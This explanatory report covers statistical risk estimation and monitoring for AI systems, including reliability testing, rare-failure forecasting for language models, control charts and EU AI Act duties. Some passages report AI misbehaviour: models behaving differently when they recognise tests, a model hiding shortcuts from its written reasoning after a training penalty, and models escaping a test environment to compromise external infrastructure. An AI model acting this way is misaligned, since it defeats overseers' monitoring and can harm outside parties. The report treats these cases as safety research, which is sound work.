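Testing for more frequent events takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would show that self-driving cars are no worse than people on those measures. But a low crash rate is only an indicator of the death rate, since one kind of car might have few but unusually severe crashes. The death rate with human drivers also changes over time; it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Test driving before release can't settle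 whether the cars cause no more deaths than human drivers do, although crash records from cars in service can add evidence later.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is far stricter. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a reason the limit is still reasonable: it allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

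In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA looked for ways to shorten such tests. One is to fix each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend to predict the final version's rate. They tried this with data from six experimental programs and a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Another is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. Calculating their combined failure rate then requires assuming that they fail independently, which no feasible test can confirm at such low rates.

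Butler and Finelli found an exception for software that receives few inputs in real use but can be tested quickly. If a program received one input a day and testers could try ten a second, testing to the same target would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million. The chest-scan software is closer to this case than to flight control, because a computer could process a year's scans quickly. The developer would run out of scans with a confirmed diagnosis long before running out of computing time.

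Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a perfect test. For someone who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that a system survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this gives a 99% chance of getting through the next ten hours, but only a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. For a 50% chance of getting through the next billion hours, the observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without a failure, or have other strong reasons for confidence.

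They then examined what those reasons could be. A development method's past success provides limited assurance. If the method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, a new observer can be only 92% confident that it will succeed on the eleventh. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system. Longer debugging brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

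Littlewood and Strigini's later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), notes that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the testers can tell a correct output from a wrong one. The review also says that how much a test can show depends on the system and the other evidence available, and it rejects the common reading of their earlier work as setting one numerical limit for all software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability in this way.

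### Certifying a system by disturbing its inputs

Levy and Perl propose a method, called RoMA, for estimating very low failure rates with far fewer tests. A public authority first sets the permitted rate. RoMA then takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in its highest-rated wrong answer. RoMA fits a normal (bell-shaped) curve to these scores and uses it to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen confidence level.

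Fitting a curve to the scores reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose the wrong answers have an average confidence of 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the system fails if one reaches 50%. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and under a normal curve a score would exceed it about once in a billion times. A few hundred altered copies would produce no scores near 50%, so this figure depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. A logistic curve with the same average and spread looks similar in the middle but has thicker tails, and it would give about one failure in 50,000.

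RoMA tests whether the scores follow a normal curve and, if they don't, applies a transformation that can sometimes correct them. With language models, the scores often fail the test even after the transformation, for example when the alterations are typing errors. Levy and Perl then suggest either counting every possible alteration, which is rarely feasible, or limiting the certificate to alterations for which the scores are normal. The second option keeps the mathematics valid, but the certificate can then exclude typing errors that users will still make.

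A second method, gRoMA, extends the result from one input to a whole category. It runs RoMA on a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. If the true average exceeds the measured average by at least *t*, the inequality limits the chance of this to

e^(−2*nt*²)

where *n* is the number of inputs. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, *n* is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million photographs a second, the test would take more than 70,000 years. Levy and Perl point out that developers can work out the sample size in advance, and that the inequality is conservative, but they don't calculate the size for their own limit.

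The example is the emergency-braking system from the earlier discussion of who should set the limit. The example divides the permitted failure rate among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and weights each by how often a car encounters it. It illustrates the procedure and contains no measured results. gRoMA starts only from photographs that the system classifies correctly, so a system that missed 5% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could still get a good score if its correct answers were stable. A developer would need a separate test of accuracy, because the certificate measures only how well the system withstands small disturbances.

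Experiments give the method some support. On 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, researchers could calculate the exact failure rates, and RoMA's estimates were within 1% of them. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. In a test with typing errors, its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values even though the scores were not normally distributed. That is accurate enough to check whether a system fails 5% of the time. But 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the aviation limit of one failure in a billion, so these results cannot support certification to that limit.

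### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Language models may receive billions of requests, called queries, a day, so a developer also wants to know about failures that a test of a few thousand would miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that produced a refusal in the test might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. The researchers measure this probability, *p*, for each query and convert it into a score:

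ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

They take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If the points lie close to a straight line, they extend it to rarer queries. In an example with invented figures, the score rises by 0.5 each time the queries become ten times rarer:

| Queries with at least this score | Score | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
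| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query would produce a harmful answer about 1% of the time. Among 100,000 queries in real use, the developer should expect the worst query to produce a harmful answer about 19% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but misses harmful answers that are worded differently.

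The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, and the new queries were of the same kind. Jones and colleagues think larger deployments need only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million, and they did not check whether it stays straight that far.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure the probability of a harmful answer to each query with fewer samples. The method changes a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference in probability. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it with a probability of 1 in 5. In 500 answers, the original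 would probably never give it, while the unsafe version would give it about 100 times. Each occurrence is counted as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005 of an answer, so 100 occurrences in 500 answers give an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

In their tests, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internal workings and another model to judge which answers are harmful. Its estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would give.

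Better measurements don't help when the test lacks an important kind of query. Suppose one query in 100 million is of a kind that easily breaks the model. A test of a million queries would probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast of Jones and colleagues can then be far too low. The forecast can also be wrong if the line bends beyond the test data. On toxic messages from real users, it underestimated the highest chance of an answer starting with an offensive word for all eleven models tested.

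Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. They block changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error on new queries fell by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, a version of the method that changes the model less typically reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. The method is useful when the developer has examples of the rare queries for training, but developers can't rely on it for a kind of attack that nobody has collected examples of yet.

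### Error bars and related test items

Scores on ordinary benchmarks also need a margin of error. If a model solves 22 of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, the hacking benchmark from the cyber risk study, its score is 55%, with a standard error of

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) = 7.9 percentage points

The 95% error bar extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 40% to 70%. An analyst who converts the score into a risk should carry this whole range through the calculation.

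Comparing two models puzzle by puzzle gives a clearer answer than comparing their error bars. Suppose a second model solves the same 22 puzzles and six more, for a score of 70%. The error bars overlap, but if the models were equally good, all six differences would favour the same model only about 3% of the time.

These calculations treat the puzzles as a random sample of the tasks that matter, and they don't account for random variation in a model's answers. Angell and colleagues gave several models 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Even a large sample leaves some uncertainty about how often a model gives a rare answer. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between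 about 0.05% and 0.18%.

The formulas also assume that the test items are independent. Suppose the chest-scan developer collects 120 scans of collapsed lungs, but they come from 40 patients with three scans each. If the software catches the collapse on one scan, it will probably catch it on the patient's other two. Statisticians estimate the effect by dividing the number of items by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

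where *m* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With a correlation of 0.5, the 120 scans carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. A perfect run would then support a limit of 5%, as for Design B, but not the 2.5% that Design A needs.

The same problem arises when testers reword questions to make a benchmark larger. Angell and colleagues wrote 25 versions of each of 309 requests, or 7,725 in total. They used a random 30% to predict the worst results among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But because the split was random, versions of the same request almost certainly ended up in both groups. Holding back every version of some requests would be a harder test of whether the method works on new requests.

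Wrong labels can also make a strict test unreliable. If 1% of the scans labelled "collapsed lung" actually showed healthy lungs, software that never made a mistake would have only a 30% chance of passing the 119-case test. The opposite error is harder to notice because collapses that every doctor overlooked are not in the test set, and the software may well miss them too.

### Test cases unlike real use

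Adding more cases does not correct a biased sample. In the earlier example, the software missed 14% of collapses on scans from an old portable scanner and 4% on the rest, or 5% overall. If the test set contained no portable scans, the developer would measure about 4% however many cases it used, and would become more confident in the wrong figure. The developer could instead test each type of scan separately and weight the results by how often the hospital uses each scanner. With 10% of scans from the portable scanner, this gives 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%, but a hospital that uses it more often would need different weights. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that software has no single reliability, because the failure rate depends on where and how people use it.

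The wording of a request can greatly affect how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated that it would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. Among 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, the highest estimate was 19%. None of the rewordings was a deliberate attempt to get round the model's safeguards. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk, so testers need to sample the different ways people might ask.

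Poor testing can also hide dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails to carry out a cyberattack looks safer, whereas chest-scan software that fails a test case looks less safe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 40 hacking tasks on any one attempt. With one attempt per task it would solve about four, but with 20 attempts per task it would solve about 35 at least once. Better tools, instructions or training could raise the number further. Jones and colleagues add that testers searching for a dangerous behaviour can miss it by looking in the wrong place, or find examples too rare to matter in practice. A failed attempt to bring out a capability is strong evidence that the model lacks it only if the testers tried at least as hard as a real attacker would.

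A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it knows it is being tested, and it recognises 90% of the test tasks. In 1,000 tests, only about 100 would show how it behaves in real use, and there is a 37% chance that it would misbehave in none of them. In that case, applying the rule of three to all 1,000 tests would give an upper bound of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem. Developers can make recognition harder by building tests from real tasks, but they can't count all 1,000 results as evidence of behaviour in real use unless they know how many tests the model recognised.

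## How do risk estimates shape monitoring after release?

Design A can pass its test and still miss more collapsed lungs a year later, after the hospital buys a new scanner or radiologists start to rely on the software. The developer can use the risk model to decide what to monitor, because any number in it that could be wrong or change is an assumption to check.

For each assumption, the developer needs an indicator to measure, a level that triggers an alarm, a deadline and an agreed action. If nobody has agreed on the action beforehand, people may argue about whether the alarm is real while patients are still being harmed. A plan for Design A might look like this, with invented figures:

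| Assumption | Indicator | Alarm level | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses 10 collapses a year | Confirmed misses | 6 in a quarter | 2 weeks | Add Design B's fast second reading until the cause is known |
| 10% of scans come from the old portable scanner | Share of scans from that scanner | Above 15% | 1 week | Recalculate the expected misses |
| The quality check rejects half of the blurred scans | Share rejected in a weekly test with 100 blurred scans | Below 40% | 1 day | Send blurred scans straight to a radiologist |
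| Radiologists notice 80% of misses in time | Share noticed when the hospital mixes old missed scans into their work | Below 70% | 1 month | Radiologists record an opinion before seeing the software's result |

Confirmed misses and the share of portable scans are risk indicators. The quality check and the radiologists are safeguards, and testing them shows whether they still protect patients. A safeguard can fail long before anyone comes to harm. Only about eight of the 400 collapsed lungs each year appear on blurred scans, so if the quality check broke, months could pass before a miss revealed the fault, whereas the weekly test would reveal it within days.

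Developers of general-purpose models also need both kinds of indicator. Suppose a filter that stopped 900 harmful requests a week now stops only 450. Either there are half as many attackers or the filter has become half as effective. The developer can find out which by sending its own harmful requests and counting how many the filter stops.

### False alarms and slow detection

A control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s, is a simple way to set an alarm level. The hospital plots the number of misses each quarter and investigates when the count reaches a fixed limit. Design A should miss 2.5 collapses a quarter on average. If misses occur independently and at a steady rate, the developer can use the Poisson distribution to calculate the chance of each count and compare different limits.

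| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter | Average time between false alarms | Chance of catching a doubled miss rate in any one quarter | Average time to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 misses | 11% | 2 years | 56% | 5 months |
| 6 misses | 4% | 6 years | 38% | 8 months |
| 7 misses | 1.4% | 18 years | 24% | 13 months |
| 8 misses | 0.4% | 59 years | 13% | 22 months |

Factories traditionally set the limit three standard deviations above the average, which here means an alarm at 8 misses. That suits a production line with thousands of items to count, but at the hospital a doubled miss rate would go undetected for almost two years on average. It would cause about 19 extra misses and about two serious harms, at one serious harm for every ten misses. With an alarm at 6, the delay would lead to about 0.65 serious harms. An alarm at 5 would reduce this to 0.45, but the hospital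 would have to investigate a false alarm about every two years. The alarm at 5 is probably worthwhile if an investigation takes an afternoon, but less so if it means taking the software out of use.

False alarms also add up. Over five years, an alarm at 6 has a 58% chance of sounding at least once even if the miss rate never changes. Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow for repeated checks by using all the evidence so far. After *n* misses in *q* quarters, the ratio

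2ⁿ × e^(−2.5*q*)

compares how likely this record would be at a doubled miss rate with how likely it would be at the expected one. Eleven misses in the first half-year give a ratio of 14, and twelve give 28. If the alarm sounds only when the ratio reaches 20, the chance that it ever sounds falsely is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks.

However, after a good record, the test is slow to detect a higher miss rate. After two years with the expected 20 misses, the ratio is about 0.002. If the miss rate then doubled, the ratio would typically take more than two further years to reach 20.

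A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by not letting good results build up. The hospital starts with a score of zero. Each quarter it adds the number of misses and subtracts 3.5, which lies between the expected 2.5 misses and the 5 expected if the miss rate doubles. If the score falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. An alarm set at a score of 3 would sound after two quarters with five misses each, although neither quarter reaches the simple chart's limit of 6. This alarm takes about as long as the simple one to catch a doubled miss rate, but it gives a false alarm about once every eight years instead of once every six.

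### Misses that nobody confirms

All these figures assume that the hospital learns of every miss by the end of the quarter. If it confirmed only half of them, a doubled miss rate would produce 2.5 confirmed misses a quarter, the same number the developer expected at the normal rate. The alarm at 6 would then catch the doubling only 4% of the time in any one quarter, instead of 38%. If the developer knew that half the misses went unconfirmed, it could lower the alarm level to 4, which would keep false alarms at about 4% but catch the doubling only 24% of the time, because there would be fewer cases to count.

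Delays in confirming misses cause a similar problem. If doctors confirm 60% of misses by the end of the quarter and the rest later, the latest count is too low to compare with older, complete counts. If the miss rate doubled, the hospital would see about three misses by the end of the quarter, close to the normal total of 2.5. The hospital should compare that count with the 1.5 misses it would normally have confirmed by then.

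Finding unknown misses takes a lot of work. Design A leaves about 18,000 scans a year unflagged, and only 10 of them show a collapsed lung. A radiologist who reread 1,000 of these scans at random would probably find no misses. The hospital would find more by rereading scans that scored just below the software's threshold, or by checking which patients later came back with a collapsed lung, but neither method gives a representative sample of all the misses.

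Developers who rely on voluntary reports may hear of very few problems. The best-known evidence comes from medicines. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that the median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%. If the same share of the chest-scan software's misses went unreported, the developer would receive about 0.6 reports a year from the example hospital, and about 1.2 if the miss rate doubled. Across 100 such hospitals, a doubling would raise the total from 60 reports a year to 120, which would be easy to see. But if the rate doubled at only one hospital, the total would hardly change. Reports could also rise only because doctors had become more willing to file them.

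### Drift

Drift is a change in a system's data or surroundings that makes its earlier performance figures outdated. The COVID-19 pandemic caused sudden drift for software that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because so many were false alarms.

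The number of alerts is a useful early indicator because the hospital can track it without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. However, a change in the number doesn't show its cause. More patients may be ill, or the software may be confusing a new disease with the one it is meant to detect. The number of alerts can also stay the same while the errors change. If a new scanner made some collapsed lungs harder to see and some healthy lungs look suspicious, the chest-scan software could flag as many scans as before, but more of them would be false alarms.

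### When an indicator improves but the risk does not

Confirmed misses can even fall while serious harm rises. In the example, radiologists notice eight of Design A's ten misses in time. Of the other two patients, one comes to serious harm, which reveals the miss, and one recovers without anyone finding out, so the hospital confirms nine misses a year. Suppose the radiologists become less careful and notice only four. Of the remaining six patients, three come to serious harm and three recover without their misses being discovered. Confirmed misses fall from nine to seven, while serious harms rise from one to three. Mixing old missed scans into the radiologists' work would reveal the problem, because the hospital already knows the right answers for those scans.

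*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a related problem that Google had when training an AI model. The model sometimes took shortcuts, and in one training run Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the model had become more likely to hide what it was doing.

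Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The penalty changed how much the model disclosed, which made the indicator less reliable. A hospital would face the same problem if it rewarded departments for reporting few misses. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some indicators out of training, and by checking the finished work as well as the model's account of it.

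### What the AI Act requires

Under the current text of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk AI systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring effort should be proportionate to the risk. Each provider must include a written monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The article sets no thresholds for action or deadlines for responding when a threshold is crossed.

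The Commission originally had the power to impose a standard template for these plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the July 2026 amendments, removed that power so that providers would have more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers of medical devices and some other regulated products can add the AI Act's requirements to the monitoring plans they already have.

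*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, separately requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which affects people in several member states. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report first. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way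 that could obscure the cause.

The reporting duty covers actual harm, so six harmless misses in a quarter would set off the hospital's alarm but would not be a serious incident. When harm does follow, the failures that count under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, and any failure to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. A provider that documents a miss rate of 2.5% therefore sets itself a stricter standard than one that documents 5%.

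One of the draft's examples of indirect harm closely resembles the chest-scan case. An AI system misreads a medical image, and a doctor then makes a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. But when the AI system is a medical device, Article 73 limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights. Patient injuries fall under separate reporting rules for medical devices, so an authority that looked only at AI Act reports would see few of them.

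The Commission was due to issue the incident guidance by August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026, but so far they have little practical effect. The rules that define high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This could discourage a provider from fixing a problem that its monitoring finds, if the fix would bring an older system under the full rules.

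Article 73 does not cover general-purpose models themselves. If such a model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risks of the most capable models, its provider reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under a different article. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover similar ones in future.

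### Revising the estimate

Monitoring should also correct the original risk estimate, even when no alarm sounds. Suppose the developer gives its estimate of 10 misses a year the same weight as one year of observation at the hospital. A simple form of Bayes' rule for counts then gives

revised misses per year = (10 + misses observed) / (1 + years observed)

Suppose the hospital confirms four misses in the first quarter and five in the second. Neither quarter reaches the alarm threshold of six, but the revised estimate is 19 / 1.5, or about 12.7 misses a year. If one miss in ten still causes serious harm, the system would cause about 1.3 serious harms a year, above the limit of one. The developer should then reconsider the design. Medical regulators can approve some kinds of software change in advance.

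The calculation has to allow for misses that nobody confirms. If the hospital finds only half of the misses, six months of monitoring counts as three months of complete records. The revised estimate is then 19 / 1.25, or about 15 misses a year. The developer should also give the original estimate less weight if conditions have changed, since tests on the old scanner are weaker evidence about the new one.

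Each step of the risk model needs its own data. Nine misses without a serious harm give the hospital little reason yet to lower the developer's estimate that each miss has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. If that estimate is right, there is a 39% chance that none of the nine would cause serious harm.

Field data are even less informative about rare disasters. A year without a major AI-enabled attack is 99% likely if the annual chance of one is 1%, and 95% likely if the chance is 5%, so one quiet year barely helps an analyst decide between the two estimates. Analysts can learn more from failed attacks and tests of the safeguards, which provide evidence about individual steps in the risk model before a disaster happens.

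## What must be written down about a risk estimate?

When new data contradict an estimate, the developer has to find out which part of it was wrong. That is possible only if the developer wrote down how it reached the figure. A reader who took no part in the work should be able to follow a chain of seven links, shown here for Design A:

1. Hazard: the software misses a collapsed lung.
2. Estimate: misses lead to two serious harms a year.
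3. Acceptability criterion: no more than one serious harm a year.
4. Control: a lower alarm threshold.
5. Test result: the software misses at most 2.5% of collapsed lungs.
6. Residual risk: one serious harm a year.
7. Monitoring: an alarm at six confirmed misses in a quarter.

If the file doesn't give the reason for the lower alarm threshold, an engineer might raise it again years later to reduce false alarms and double the misses without realising it. Without a date for the criterion, nobody can check that the developer set it before the test results came in.

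### What EU law requires in the file

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep that documentation up to date. If the system is also a medical device, like the chest-scan software, one file covers both sets of rules. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which cover every link in the chain.

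| Link | What Annex IV requires |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Estimate, criterion and residual risk | A detailed description of the risk management system |
| Control | The main design choices, with their reasons, assumptions and trade-offs, and the measures for human oversight |
| Test result | The test data and metrics, signed and dated test reports, and the accuracy overall and for specific groups of people |
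| Monitoring | The plan for monitoring after release |

Annex IV covers the estimate and the criterion only through the general duty to describe the risk management system, and it does not mention an uncertainty range. A reader could work out a range for the miss rate from the test reports, but not for a figure based on judgement, such as the 10% chance that a miss causes serious harm, unless the provider records how sure the experts were.

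The draft standard *AI Risk Management* has separate clauses for a risk management plan and a risk management file. The plan sets out how the provider will manage the risk. The draft defines the file as the records and other documents that risk management produces, a definition it takes from the standard for medical devices. Each test plan belongs in the file, so a reviewer can compare what the testers planned with what they did. The standard is scheduled for publication in March 2027, and its wording may still change.

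### Regulator, customer and public

Regulators can see the most documentation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*, a provider must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

The customer, such as the hospital, receives instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could affect its accuracy, and foreseeable uses that could create risks. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for specific groups of people. The German technical association VDE adds that the instructions should state the residual risks the provider has accepted.

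The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions to state which accuracy metrics the provider used. The choice matters a great deal when the condition is rare. Design A makes 1,610 errors in 20,000 scans (10 misses and 1,600 false alarms), so it is 92% accurate. The original software missed twice as many collapsed lungs but was 97% accurate, and a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. The hospital therefore needs the miss rate and the number of false alarms separately. Annex IV requires the provider to explain in the file why its metrics suit the system. A recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, urges providers to give customers performance figures without misleading statements.

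The public sees less. Providers of systems such as CV-screening tools must register them in an EU database. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what they submit, including the tool's purpose, a short description of how it works, a declaration that it complies with the law, and usually the instructions for use. The list does not include the risk estimate, the acceptability criterion or the test reports. A job applicant could therefore look up a tool's stated accuracy, but not how much harm its provider considered acceptable. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must name the exemption, but doesn't have to submit its reasoning. Developers of frontier models publish some risk information of their own in system cards and risk reports.

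### A model entry

Other people can check and reuse a risk figure only if they know what it measures, where it came from and when it stops being valid. An entry for Design A could look like this. The whole example is invented, including the test result and dates.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software misses a collapsed lung on a chest scan |
| Harm and unit | Serious harms to patients per year |
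| Population and period | One hospital, for 12 months from release: 20,000 scans, of which 400 show a collapsed lung and 10% come from the old portable scanner |
| Criterion | No more than 1 serious harm a year, using the upper confidence bound for the miss rate; set on 2 March 2026, before testing |
| Control | Lower alarm threshold |
| Test result | 6 misses in 471 collapsed lungs; upper confidence bound 2.5% at 95% confidence |
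| Residual risk | 400 × 2.5% × 10% = 1 serious harm a year |
| Data | The miss rate comes from the test, and the number of collapsed lungs from hospital records |
| Judgement | Three radiologists estimate that doctors notice 80% of misses in time and that half of the other patients come to serious harm |
| Uncertainty range | 0.5 to 2 serious harms a year, if doctors notice between 90% and 60% of misses |
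| Assumptions | The test scans resemble the hospital's; the misses that remain are no more dangerous than those the new threshold prevents; doctors stay as careful as before |
| Other harm | 80 unnecessary procedures a year after false alarms (separate entry) |
| Reasons to revise | 6 confirmed misses in a quarter; more than 15% of scans from the portable scanner; doctors notice fewer than 70% of misses; any software update |
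| Version and date | Version 2.0, 1 September 2026, signed by the head of testing |

The software did better in the test than the entry assumes. Six misses in 471 is a rate of 1.3%, which would lead to about 0.5 serious harms a year. The developer uses the upper bound instead to allow for luck in the test.

The developer made no such allowance for the doctors. If the doctors noticed only 60% of the misses, the same calculation would give two serious harms a year, twice the limit. The entry separates data from judgement, so a reviewer can spot this weakness and ask the hospital to observe its radiologists.

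The entry also shows a gap in the monitoring plan. If doctors noticed 75% of the misses, the residual risk would be 1.25 serious harms a year, which is above the limit, but the alarm sounds only when they notice fewer than 70%. The developer may have chosen that level to avoid false alarms. If so, the developer should record that reason in the file and explain how the hospital would detect a smaller decline.

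### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A file with hundreds of entries can still lack such an argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

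The main claim for Design A is that it leads to no more than one serious harm a year at the hospital. This rests on three smaller claims: the hospital sees no more than 400 collapsed lungs a year, the software misses at most 2.5% of them, and at most 10% of the misses cause serious harm. The argument is that the risk is the product of these three numbers. The evidence is the hospital's records, the test report and the radiologists' estimates.

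This argument compares a risk with a threshold. A developer can also use numbers to support a claim that a system is no worse than what it replaces, by stating beforehand how large a difference would matter and then showing that the true difference is probably smaller.

Other arguments use no numbers, and their weak point is often an assumption. In Lee and colleagues' example of reasoning by analogy, a developer infers that a diagnostic tool is safe because it has the same safety features as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface is new. But a new interface can change how doctors respond to errors, as the boxes around suspicious areas may have done in the chest X-ray experiment. The developer would need evidence that doctors catch errors as well with the new interface as with the old one.

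### A risk score of 0.18

To illustrate statistical reasoning, Lee and colleagues describe an organisation with a risk threshold of 0.25 for a new AI system. The system receives a "risk score" of 0.18 based on testing and field data. Because this score is below the threshold, the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment.

The comparison is correct, but it omits the harm and the unit. If 0.18 were the expected number of serious harms a year, it would be well within the chest-scan software's limit. If it were the chance of serious harm per scan, the example hospital would expect 3,600 serious harms a year. The score also has no range, and a range from 0.10 to 0.30 would cross the 0.25 threshold. A reader can't tell who chose that threshold, whether they chose it before the tests, or what change in the system would require a new score.

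The example is only a few sentences long, and Lee and colleagues propose a much stricter template for such arguments. It requires definitions of the metrics, a rule fixed beforehand for combining them, an analysis of uncertainty and of the worst case, and a record of how the organisation chose its thresholds. An entry that followed the template would include answers to most of these questions.

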